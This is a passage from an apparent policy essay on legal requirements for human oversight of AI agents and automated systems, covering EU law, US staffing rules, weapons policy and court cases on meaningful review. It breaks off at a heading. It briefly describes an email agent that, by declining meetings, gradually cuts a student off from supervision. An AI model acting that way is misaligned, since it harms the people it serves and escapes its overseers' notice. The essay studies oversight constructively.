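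Article 14 sets duties for the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. The provider must design the system so that its overseers can understand its abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, and interpret its output. Overseers must also be able to stop the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output. The Act requires these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", so a system that sorts exam papers may need less provision for oversight than one that assesses asylum claims.

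Article 26 applies to the deployer, here the lender. The lender must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the agent, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the agent appears to endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the lender must suspend its use.

Neither article generally requires anyone to approve each refusal, though Article 14(5) requires two people to confirm certain biometric identifications. Baum and Laux argue that good oversight under Article 14 may protect people better than an approver who signs off on each case without scrutiny. An overseer who tracks the lender's refusals could notice that the agent has started refusing people who recently changed jobs.

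But having an overseer doesn't by itself provide the human involvement that would take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. Someone who could stop the agent but never looks at the woman's application is not involved in the decision about her, so the lender would still need one of the three exceptions. An approver isn't necessarily an overseer either, so a lender will have to comply with each law separately once both apply.

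The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Annex III fields, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. According to White & Case, businesses needed more time partly because the technical standards and guidelines were unfinished. Until the rules apply, the GDPR is the main EU law the car lender has to consider.

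### Whether anyone can oversee an agent this way

The EU drafted Article 14 before AI agents were in wide use. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that it rests on two assumptions that are often untrue of agents: that overseers can understand what the system is doing in real time, and that they can halt or reverse its actions. Agents may work too fast for anyone to follow, and may pass tasks to other agents. A stop button is useful only if someone knows when to press it, which is difficult when the agent meets unforeseen situations. Overseers can undo an agent's work only if they can return to an earlier safe state, which some actions make impossible.

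They add that the company responsible for an agent often builds it on another company's model, and that the Act doesn't entitle the agent's builder to enough information about that model to explain the agent's behaviour to overseers.

The objection is weak for the refused car loan, because the refusal is a single output, the bank statements are on file, and the lender can reverse the decision the next morning. The objection is stronger if the agent also handles approved loans. If the agent pays out €10,000, reports the debt to a credit agency and sells the loan to an investor, all within a minute, stopping it afterwards would not undo the payment or the sale.

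Article 14 requires that overseers be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output. The "or" suggests that the power to block a payment before it goes out could be enough. On that reading, a provider can comply even if some of the agent's actions are irreversible, as long as the agent pauses before taking them.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends much the same. For irreversible actions, it calls for confirmation before high-impact steps, a way to undo actions where feasible, and limits that the deployer can adjust. While a step awaits approval, the agent should continue any work that doesn't depend on it, so that confirmations don't become a bottleneck. The loan agent could hold the €10,000 until an employee released it (human in the loop) and meanwhile assess other applicants (human on the loop).

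Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) give the best reply on the first assumption, about understanding the agent, in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. They accept that approving every action defeats the purpose of an agent, and that reviewing overall patterns afterwards is too late to prevent some harms. So they build on the anticipatory control that Baum and Laux described, in which a person sets the agent's limits in advance and revises them after inspecting the record of its work. The person would also specify the values the agent must respect and when it must hand over to a human.

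Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's email. It declines a series of meetings, each for a sensible reason, and gradually cuts a student off from supervision. No single refusal would have alarmed anyone watching. Telling the agent to protect supervision meetings could have prevented the problem, and regularly reading the record could have revealed it. The car lender could likewise tell its agent that a change of employer is not a job loss, have it refer doubtful cases to an employee, and review a batch of refusals every week.

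For this to work, the person must be able to express the instructions as reasons and not just as a list of rules, compare the agent's behaviour with them, and change them in a way that alters what the agent does. Baum and colleagues match these conditions to the abilities listed in Article 14. For instance, comparing behaviour with instructions corresponds to understanding and monitoring the system, and being able to change the instructions, together with automatic tripwires, helps the person override and stop it.

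The proposal deals with legibility fairly well, because an overseer who can check the record against clear instructions needn't follow the agent live. It does less about reversibility, because someone still has to anticipate what should trigger its tripwires. Gardhouse and colleagues raise the same problem about stop buttons. The problem seems manageable for many irreversible steps, though. Although the lender can't predict which payment will be a mistake, it knows that payments are hard to recover, so it can make the agent pause before each one.

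The two papers agree more about today's agents than about the law. Baum and colleagues concede that deployed agents do not yet seem to meet their conditions in any substantial sense. They conclude that companies should postpone high-risk uses that need this kind of oversight until agents meet those conditions. They leave open whether going ahead would break Article 14, because the oversight the Act requires depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. They also warn that written instructions and regular inspections can turn into "oversight theatre", which satisfies a regulator without changing what the agent does.

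It is also unclear how much of this work the Act makes the lender do. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, which must describe the oversight measures, so a lender that ignored them would be in breach. Gardhouse and colleagues therefore seem too pessimistic when they say that providers must design for oversight but deployers don't have to implement the measures that providers specify. Vague instructions, however, would leave the lender with little to implement. If the lender wrote detailed rules of its own, a regulator might consider them a "substantial modification" of the system, which could make the lender its provider and give it the design duties as well.

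### Dismissed couriers and deleted posts

Two other EU laws require human involvement in particular decisions by online platforms. The 2024 platform work directive protects people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers, even if they are self-employed. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that causes equivalent harm. A delivery company's agent could flag a courier for repeated late deliveries, but it could not lock the courier out of the app.

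This is stricter than Article 22 of the GDPR, because the company can't avoid it by getting the courier's consent or by arguing that automation is necessary for the contract. The courier also doesn't have to request human involvement. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. In a state that missed the deadline, a courier generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, and may have to rely on the GDPR in the meantime.

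Under the Digital Services Act, software may delete a user's post or suspend an account without anyone's approval. If the user complains through the platform's internal system, however, the platform must decide the complaint under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and "not solely on the basis of automated means". Small companies are mostly exempt. An agent can sort the complaints and draft replies, but a platform would probably break the rule if it let the agent settle every complaint while a manager read a weekly summary, because no human would have contributed to any of the decisions.

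## Vehicles, power plants and weapons

Staffing rules require a qualified person at a post but mostly don't specify how to divide the work between that person and the machine. An airliner must carry two pilots even while the autopilot is flying it. If the pilots steer by hand for 15 minutes of a ten-hour flight, software controls the aircraft for more than 97% of the journey, and the airline still complies with the crew rule. By contrast, the EU's rule for couriers requires a human to make the decision to suspend an account but doesn't require anyone to watch the app.

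A company can therefore comply with a staffing rule while software makes nearly every control decision. It just can't send the person home.

| Machine | Who must be there under US rules | What software may do |
|---|---|---|
| Existing nuclear reactor | Licensed operators, one of them at the controls | Hold conditions steady and shut the reactor down in an emergency |
| Airliner | Two pilots | Fly most of the route and, with suitable equipment, land |
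| Small drone | A remote pilot in command, normally with the drone in sight | Fly a programmed route |
| Freight train | Usually two crew members | Work the throttle and apply the brakes |
| Driverless taxi in California | Nobody aboard, but remote staff on call | Drive the whole trip |

### Reactor operators

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates US civilian reactors, examines and licenses reactor operators individually. Under section 50.54 of its regulations, only these operators, and trainees working under them, may manipulate the controls of an existing power reactor. The regulations define controls as the mechanisms that directly affect the reactor's power level or its reactivity (how far the chain reaction tends to speed up or slow down). A plant with one running reactor needs at least two senior operators and two operators on every shift. Someone with a licence must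 be at the controls at all times, and a senior operator must be in the control room.

A nuclear reactor's operators don't have to approve an emergency shutdown. If pressure or temperature crosses a set limit, the protection system inserts the control rods within seconds.

NRC's *Task I.A Operating Personnel* describes how the NRC revised its shift-staffing rules after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back the flow of cooling water, and part of the core melted. Despite the operators' mistakes, the NRC responded by requiring more operators and better training, presumably because the automatic systems of the time could not have handled everything else that went wrong.

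According to K&L Gates, section 50.54 does not allow load following, in which a reactor automatically raises and lowers its output in response to outside signals as demand for electricity changes. At an existing plant, an AI agent could recommend a change in output, but a licensed operator would have to make it.

Companies that build new reactors can choose to follow Part 53, a different set of rules that the NRC (2026) issued in March and that took effect on 29 April (Hogan Lovells, *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*). Part 53 lets a company justify the size of its crew by analysis. It also relaxes operator licensing at plants that can meet the safety criteria for accidents without any human action. These plants may use "generally licensed" operators, who qualify as a class and do not need individual NRC licences (Perkins Coie, *NRC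 Finalizes New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework*).

Part 53 also permits load following. Under eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, either an automatic protection system, an automated control system or an operator must be able to refuse an unsafe demand immediately. A signal from the grid could therefore raise a new reactor's output from 60% to 80% without anyone approving the change.

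People keep several jobs even at the most automated of these plants. Only an operator may manipulate the controls by hand, and another eCFR section requires a design that lets operators start a shutdown immediately "from their location". When workers load fuel, a qualified operator must normally supervise them and have no other duties. If an emergency calls for a step that the plant's licence forbids, a senior or generally licensed operator must approve it first. That last rule puts a human in the loop, but the rest of Part 53 mostly concerns who is on duty.

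### Pilots in the cockpit and on the ground

*Composition of flight crew*, a regulation on CustomsMobile, requires US airlines to fly with at least two pilots, one of them in command. One person can't fill two required posts at once, and software can't serve as the second pilot because it can't hold a pilot's certificate. But the rule doesn't require a pilot to handle the controls, and in very thick fog an airline's procedures may require the autopilot to land the plane while the pilots monitor it. Unlike the mechanic who signs an aircraft back into service, the pilots don't vouch for each thing the autopilot does.

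On smaller commercial aircraft, such as air taxis, US rules let an autopilot replace the second pilot but not the only pilot. eCFR's *Composition of flight crew* requires a second in command on any aircraft with ten or more passenger seats. With nine or fewer, an operator that would otherwise need a second pilot to carry passengers while flying on instruments can get permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to use an approved autopilot instead.

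Aircraft makers would like to let one airline pilot rest while the other flies the cruise alone. The EU's aviation safety agency studied the idea and concluded in 2025 that nobody could yet show it to be as safe as having two pilots at work. A second pilot can notice the first one's mistakes, and can take over if the first falls ill, which an autopilot designed for normal flight may not be able to do.

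For drones under 55 pounds, the FAA requires a certificated remote pilot in command, who is responsible for the flight. The drone may follow a programmed route by itself, but the pilot must be able to direct it when necessary and, without a waiver, may be in charge of only one drone at a time. The pilot or an observer must keep the drone in sight. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* points out that this is a serious limitation after a disaster, when the area to inspect may stretch for dozens of miles.

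In August 2025 the FAA proposed a rule, Part 108, for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. It would cover deliveries, farming and inspection but not carrying people, according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025). The proposal would replace the individual pilot with a company that names an operations supervisor, who is responsible for all its flights, and flight coordinators, who monitor the drones and step in if necessary. Neither would need a pilot's certificate, and one coordinator could oversee several drones. The drones would mostly fly themselves, and people would direct them with simple commands instead of a joystick.

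The FAA has not yet finalised its rule on drone flights beyond visual line of sight. In January, AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026) gave the end of March as a possible date. The White House's regulatory office has had the final text since 10 July and was still reviewing it on 3 December, four days before the statutory deadline (Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Until a new rule takes effect, most commercial operators need a waiver for each such flight.

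One of the hardest questions is how drones should avoid other aircraft without a pilot on board to see them. The FAA's proposal would in some circumstances require crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position electronically, such as old ones without a transmitter, to give way to drones that their pilots might not be able to see. The FAA reopened public comment on this part in January, and Ryan reports that Congress's audit office later found gaps in the agency's planning for collision avoidance.

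### Train crews

The Federal Railroad Administration adopted a rule in 2024 that requires at least two crew members on most trains, except for certain one-person operations the agency considers low-risk. Railroads need approval to start most new one-person operations and must then report on their safety every year, according to Trains' *FRA issues rule requiring two-person train crews*. The rule was still in force in August 2026, when it appeared in eCFR's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024).

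Railroads can ask to run trains with smaller crews. In April 2026 the agency invited comments on First Coast Railroad's request to use one-person crews, according to PRIA's *One-Person Train Crews* (2026).

There is little evidence for requiring two crew members rather than one. Pete Buttigieg, then transportation secretary, cited "common sense" and freight trains more than 3 miles long. The railroads' trade association replied that no evidence linked crew size to safety, and Trains notes that the agency had itself dropped a similar proposal in 2019. But a lack of evidence does not show that one person is as safe as two. The second person matters most when something breaks, mainly for work that control software can't do. If a coupling fails near the back of a 3-mile train, someone has to walk about an hour to reach it, and a lone engineer would have to leave the locomotive.

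The US two-person crew rule sets how many people must be aboard a train, but it doesn't determine whether a person or software drives. On many US freight trains, software already controls the throttle for long stretches to save fuel, and a separate safety system brakes automatically if the crew misses a signal. In Western Australia, the mining company Rio Tinto runs iron-ore trains with nobody aboard. A US railroad with equally capable software would usually still need two people aboard, unless the Federal Railroad Administration approved an exception.

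### Cars with nobody aboard

Driving is the main activity for which US states have stopped requiring a person at the controls. Arizona, California, Texas and several other states let companies carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Since 2017, Texas has treated the owner of the driving system as the vehicle's operator under its traffic laws, whether or not the owner is in the car.

California regulates autonomous vehicles through permits, under rules it overhauled in April 2026. A company must test with a safety driver aboard, then without one, before it can apply to offer a commercial service. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), cars must cover 50,000 miles in each test phase and heavy trucks must cover 500,000. The company must also submit a safety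 case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

Remote staff take over some of the driver's work. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* distinguishes a remote driver, who steers or brakes in real time, from a remote assistant, who advises the software. If a fallen tree blocks the street, for example, an assistant can suggest a way round it, but the software still steers. If nobody can resolve the problem, the car is supposed to bring itself to a stable stop.

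California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies to continuously monitor each driverless car and its communication link. Since July 2026, companies have also had to certify that emergency officials can reach remote staff within 30 seconds. The staff must be able to immobilise the car or have it moved. If a fire chief marks off a burning block, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. Because there is no driver to ticket, police send the company a notice when its car breaks a traffic law.

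The law requires people to supervise driverless taxis, but it doesn't require anyone to approve individual maneuvers, such as a left turn, or to be in the car to take over.

The DMV can also require a test driver or support worker in each vehicle if it finds an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before it could finish investigating. It can add this restriction to a company's permit immediately, and can likewise cut the number of cars, close certain roads to them, or shorten their hours. The company can ask for a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force meanwhile.

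The DMV used this power on 11 November 2026, when it barred Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, from operating or testing its driverless cars on California's freeways. Three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another appeared to try to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the DMV had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May, and the freeway ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

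Waymo replied that the construction-site incidents caused no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It also paused its freeway service in the rest of the country. It had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, and it kept running on city streets (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

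Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which Fortune reported in November. The DMV's order is still reasonable, because a good average doesn't rule out a particular weakness, and the people at risk were road workers on foot. Remote assistance may not help much with this kind of mistake, because if the software doesn't recognise that a lane is closed, nothing prompts it to request advice.

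European laws give a person a more definite role. Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas since 2021, but a human "technical supervisor" must be able to deactivate the vehicle remotely and authorise manoeuvres it proposes when it is stuck. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensed operators to be responsible for journeys with no one in charge inside the vehicle. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in 2027.

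### Weapons and "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The January 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human to approve every strike, though people often cite US policy as if it did. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive sets out how the military may obtain such weapons, whereas a rule requiring approval for each strike would ban them.

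The Congressional Research Service says the human judgement can be about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and that the standard does not require manual control. Suppose a commander judges that a square of open country, 5 km on each side, is likely to contain enemy tanks and unlikely to contain civilians. The commander launches ten drones to search it for an hour and attack any enemy tanks they recognise. A drone that finds one after 50 minutes can attack without asking anyone. Under the directive, a weapon that can't keep to the intended area and time must break off or get further input from its operator. The law of war also applies, so the commander could not lawfully send the drones over a crowded town if they couldn't tell a tank from a bus.

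The directive does require human approval at an earlier stage. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them, though the deputy secretary can waive the review in an urgent military need. Some systems are exempt from this review, including human-supervised defences that protect a ship or base from sudden attack. A missile detected 20 km away and flying at 700 metres a second will arrive in under 29 seconds. If 12 arrive together, a sailor who had to approve each shot would have little more than two seconds per missile, which is hardly enough time to do more than accept the computer's choice.

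The directive is internal policy, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. A law passed in December 2023 requires the defense secretary to tell Congress about any change within 30 days. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone work. DefenseScoop reports that an internal memo dated 30 November 2026 sets a target for the command to begin operating by October 2027. Creating the command does not by itself change the standard, but commanders could have to apply it much more often.

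US nuclear weapons policy is much closer to what people imagine the directive to be. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In December 2024 Congress added a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out such a decision. A system that fired unless an officer objected would violate that principle, because the officer's silence would count as approval. Neither document is an enforceable ban, and a new administration can replace a posture review.

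The review's word "informing" matters because a president would rely on warnings that software had helped to produce. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly reported a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. A shift rule had put Petrov at his desk, but his presence mattered because he doubted the system and his superiors were waiting for his report.

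No treaty yet sets a specific standard of human control for autonomous weapons. At a UN arms conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments agreed to start developing international rules. Experts have two years to draft a text, and The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

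The drafters will have to choose the stage at which human judgement is required. If they adopt something like the American wording, a commander could satisfy it by choosing where and when to use the weapon. If they require a person to approve each target, they will need an exception for the missile defences that navies already use, and governments will probably argue about how many other weapons it should cover.

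## When a human's approval satisfies the law

A sailor who presses a button with only two seconds per missile has hardly decided anything. Similar doubts arise when the law requires a human decision on a loan, dismissal or medical claim and the company can show only that somebody clicked a button. European privacy law has gone furthest in working out what more is needed, because companies can avoid the EU and British rules on automated decisions by showing meaningful human involvement.

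### What counts as meaningful involvement

Under the ICO's draft guidance, the person must have the authority to alter the decision and enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks. Before the decision applies to anyone, they must also take into account the data behind it. The table applies these tests to the refused car loan, where the agent mistook a change of employer for a lost job.

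| Test | Probably enough | Probably not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The employee can grant the loan against the agent's advice | The employee can only add a comment to the file |
| Evidence | The employee reads the bank statements | The employee sees only a score |
| Competence | The employee knows that the agent can misread a gap between salaries | The employee has had no training on the agent |
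| Time | The employee can spend ten minutes on a difficult file | The employee must clear 300 files an hour |
| Timing | The employee looks before the refusal goes out | The employee looks a week later |

The draft sets no minimum review time. But a reviewer who handles 300 files an hour has 12 seconds for each, which is too little for anyone to weigh six months of bank statements.

The employee has to meet these criteria for every decision. If the lender spot-checks one refusal in 20, the other 19 remain solely automated. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement in its decisions. A decision can still have meaningful human involvement when software does much of the work. In one of the ICO's examples of this, a clocking-in system flags a worker who is often late, and a manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. The ICO wants organisations to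 keep a record of how the person took part.

The European Commission takes a similar view of authority under the AI Act. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), under the Commission's draft guidelines, adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person can't in fact overturn the output.

The British guidance is not final. The ICO published the draft on 31 March 2026, and the consultation closed on 29 May, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. On 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) explains that the final version will also inform a statutory code of practice. The main tests probably won't change much, because the ICO was already advising in 2019 that reviewers need the "authority and competence"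 to go against a recommendation, and must weigh and interpret it.

### When the score is the decision

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has held that software can count as making a decision even when another organisation formally makes it afterwards. A German lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her, it told her the score and outlined its methods. It withheld how it weighted the factors as a trade secret and said its clients made the actual decisions.

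The German court that referred the case pointed out that this could leave someone like OQ without an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the lender's decision, and the lender couldn't explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to contract with the person. The Court noted that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases" (quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*). Treating the score as mere preparation would have let companies circumvent Article 22.

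A supplier of AI agents could be in SCHUFA's position. If it rents a loan-assessing agent to 20 banks, and their employees refuse nearly everyone the agent rates poorly, the supplier may itself be making automated decisions and need its own exception. How much reliance is too much remains unclear. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court took the description of the lenders' reliance from the referring court, so it did not have to decide how to treat an employee who reads every file carefully and still agrees with the score 97% of the time.

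### Uber's dismissed drivers

Uber had people review its software's findings, but it could not persuade the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that their review had made much difference. The case concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had permanently closed for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber said that its software looked for signs of fraud and that two members of its risk team then made the final decision. Internal rules told those employees to examine facts beyond the software's output.

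In April 2023 the court held that three of the four dismissals were solely automated. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted those drivers. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that Uber had not shown that the review by a team in Krakow was "much more than a purely symbolic act". The fourth driver had a personal interview before losing the account, so the court found real human intervention sufficiently plausible in that case.

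So the company had to prove that someone had followed its written procedure, and the procedure itself was not enough. The ruling doesn't mean that every review needs an interview, but an interview leaves evidence and can give the reviewer information the software lacked, such as that a closed bridge caused a suspicious detour. A company that doesn't interview people could record which documents the reviewer opened and the reasons for their decision.

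In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers between 2018 and 2022. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). The authority found that Uber's systems had temporarily suspended drivers suspected of fraud, and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low ratings. In *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator CNIL describes a "complete absence of human intervention".

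Uber has appealed. It says it never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It also calls the fine disproportionate, because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. Even if Uber is right about permanent deactivations, human review at that point would come too late for temporary suspensions. If the software suspends a driver on Friday night and an employee restores the account on Monday, the driver has still lost the weekend's fares.

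### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

In 2023 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had refused about 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software compared the test or treatment on each claim with the patient's diagnosis and passed mismatches to the doctors, who signed the refusals in batches.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours, or two and a half weeks of full-time work for one doctor. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full time for the two months. It is hard to see how anyone could have read a patient's records in 1.2 seconds.

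Cigna replied that the process used simple sorting technology, not AI, and helped it pay doctors faster for routine tests and treatments. It also said the reviews came after treatment, so they didn't deny anyone care. But patients could still get the bill.

Cigna could also argue that a human made the decision earlier, by setting the rule that it would not pay for a certain test with a certain diagnosis. The ICO accepts that software applying a rule set by a human may not be making a decision of its own. But this argument helps an insurer only where the law allows a general rule to settle the claim. It fails if a statute or an insurance plan requires a doctor to judge whether the individual patient needed the test.

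Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed, without deciding whether the reviews were lawful.

### How well people catch errors

Even a reviewer with authority, training and time may agree with a system when it is wrong, a tendency called automation bias. In a randomised crossover study published in 2023, Wang and colleagues had forty clinicians look for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans with and without an AI's help. Bauer notes that automation bias caused 45.5% of the errors the clinicians made with the AI's help.

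The clinicians' accuracy rose with the AI's help, from about 87% to about 96%. Out of 1,000 scans, they would make about 130 errors alone and 40 with the AI. About 18 of those 40 would come from automation bias, which is nearly half of the errors but only about 2% of the scans. A human check is supposed to catch those 18 errors.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) summarises a survey of more than a hundred studies. The survey compared people working with AI against either the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. On average the combination did worse, with the losses in decision tasks. Where the human was better than the AI, adding AI improved the results, but where the AI was better, adding a human made them worse. A clinician with AI can therefore do better than a clinician without it and still do worse than the AI alone. As agents improve, a rule that requires human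 approval may make decisions somewhat less accurate, and the case for it will depend more on accountability.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found frustrating as well as ineffective. They preferred to look for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrate on borderline marks. The workshops, with four groups of three, explored how people approach such work, so they give no error rate to compare with the knee study's.

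The same paper cites four conditions for effective oversight: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, self-control, and the motivation to do the job properly. The legal tests cover power and knowledge fairly well, but largely leave out whether the reviewer is tired, bored or in a hurry to finish.

Those omissions are serious for agents, which may ask for approval many times during one task. In a review of research on people who oversee agents, Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. In one study they cite, experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Similarly, a finance director might approve a plan to "pay three overdue invoices" without checking which bank accounts the agent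 then pays.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn that people who rely on automation lose the skills they need to check it. Much of their evidence about agents comes from software developers, some of it self-reported, so it is better evidence of why approvals fail than of how often they do.

### Two objections to human review

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In a 2022 paper that Wilson and colleagues quote, he objects that such rules rely, without evidence, on people being able to oversee algorithms effectively. If people can't, the rules reassure the public without making the system safer. They also give an agency what Green calls a "loophole" to adopt a flawed algorithm that it could not have defended without human oversight, and to avoid accountability for the harm because an official approved each decision.

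Businesses' descriptions of their systems lend some support to this. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, observes that many organisations label their systems "decision support" instead of automated decision-making. It cites a survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its output, but only 67% reported significant checking. The organisations reported this themselves, so the true figures may be lower.

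People can also lose legal rights when a human is involved in a decision. The Amsterdam court ordered Uber to explain its decisions to the three drivers it had dismissed automatically, and a lower court later made it pay €584,000 for failing to comply in two drivers' cases, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*. The driver who got an interview did not win the same explanation. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), criticises the court's narrow reading of the right. When an algorithm plays a crucial part in a decision that a human finally makes, the person affected has just as much reason to want an explanation.

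Green's argument depends on what would happen without the rule. If an agency would otherwise have abandoned a bad algorithm, requiring an official's approval does harm by making the algorithm acceptable. But if the agency would have run it unchecked, even a mediocre reviewer might help. The knee study also suggests that a good system with a fallible reviewer can do better than people working alone. Under Green's own proposal, which doesn't depend on individual reviewers, an agency would have to show before adopting an algorithm that it is suitable and that evidence supports the planned human oversight. The agency would then need approval through a democratic public process.

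Elish objects that the reviewer can become a "moral crumple zone". A worker with little real control takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside. One of her examples is the Three Mile Island accident, where the operators took much of the blame although their instruments had misled them.

A more recent crash followed the same pattern. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show on a phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver had plainly neglected the job, but the job Uber had created consisted largely of watching a car drive itself, which people do badly.

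Blaming the reviewer is sometimes reasonable. A lawyer's signature is valuable because the lawyer answers for the filing and can refuse to sign if they haven't checked it. The clerk who must clear 300 files an hour can't realistically refuse. It seems fair to hold reviewers responsible when they have the authority, evidence, training and time to decide, and to hold the employer responsible when it has withheld them. The California bill that would protect health workers from liability for harm caused by an AI system addresses Elish's concern, but complete immunity could also give reviewers less reason to look closely.

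### Making the review count

Reviewers can guard against automation bias by gathering their own evidence. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. The lender could therefore have its employee read the bank statements and record a provisional decision before seeing the agent's recommendation. The California employment bill and the Washington school bill would require something similar.

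This takes nearly as long as working without the agent, so it makes most sense for the decisions that hurt people most. If the agent approves 45,000 of 50,000 applications and an employee spends ten minutes reviewing each of the other 5,000, the reviews take about 830 hours, compared with more than 8,300 hours for all 50,000.

Reviewers also need protection when they disagree with the system. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) relays the regulator's advice that reviewers must be confident they will not be penalised for overriding it. A lender that ranks employees by the number of files they clear indirectly penalises those who disagree, because writing the required explanation takes longer than clicking to agree. The proposed federal Right to Override Act would protect healthcare workers who override a system's output.

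Companies can measure whether reviewers are really deciding. In 2019 the ICO advised flagging reviewers who routinely agree with the system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output, because the law may treat their decisions as solely automated. But a high agreement rate is ambiguous by itself, since a careful reviewer will also agree with a very accurate agent nearly every time.

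An independent sample can separate the two explanations. Suppose the agent recommends 10,000 refusals, and a second team decides a random 500 of those cases without seeing the recommendations. If that team finds 20 refusals wrong, about 400 of the 10,000 are probably wrong. If the original reviewers overturned only 40, they caught at most about a tenth of the errors, even if their notes look diligent. In Utah's prescription trial, the first doctor declined to approve 9% of the renewals that the AI recommended, which at least suggests that the doctors were reading them.

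Such a sample tests the reviewers but can't replace them where the law requires a human to decide every case. Sampling may be enough where the law requires only supervision, as it does for most of a brokerage's correspondence.

Companies can also design the work so that people stay alert. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to notice fatigue, and deliberately slowing down approval at important steps. Before an agent pays a new supplier, for example, the reviewer might have to type the last four digits of the account number from the original contract. This takes perhaps a minute and requires the reviewer to open the contract.

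## How to classify an agent's action

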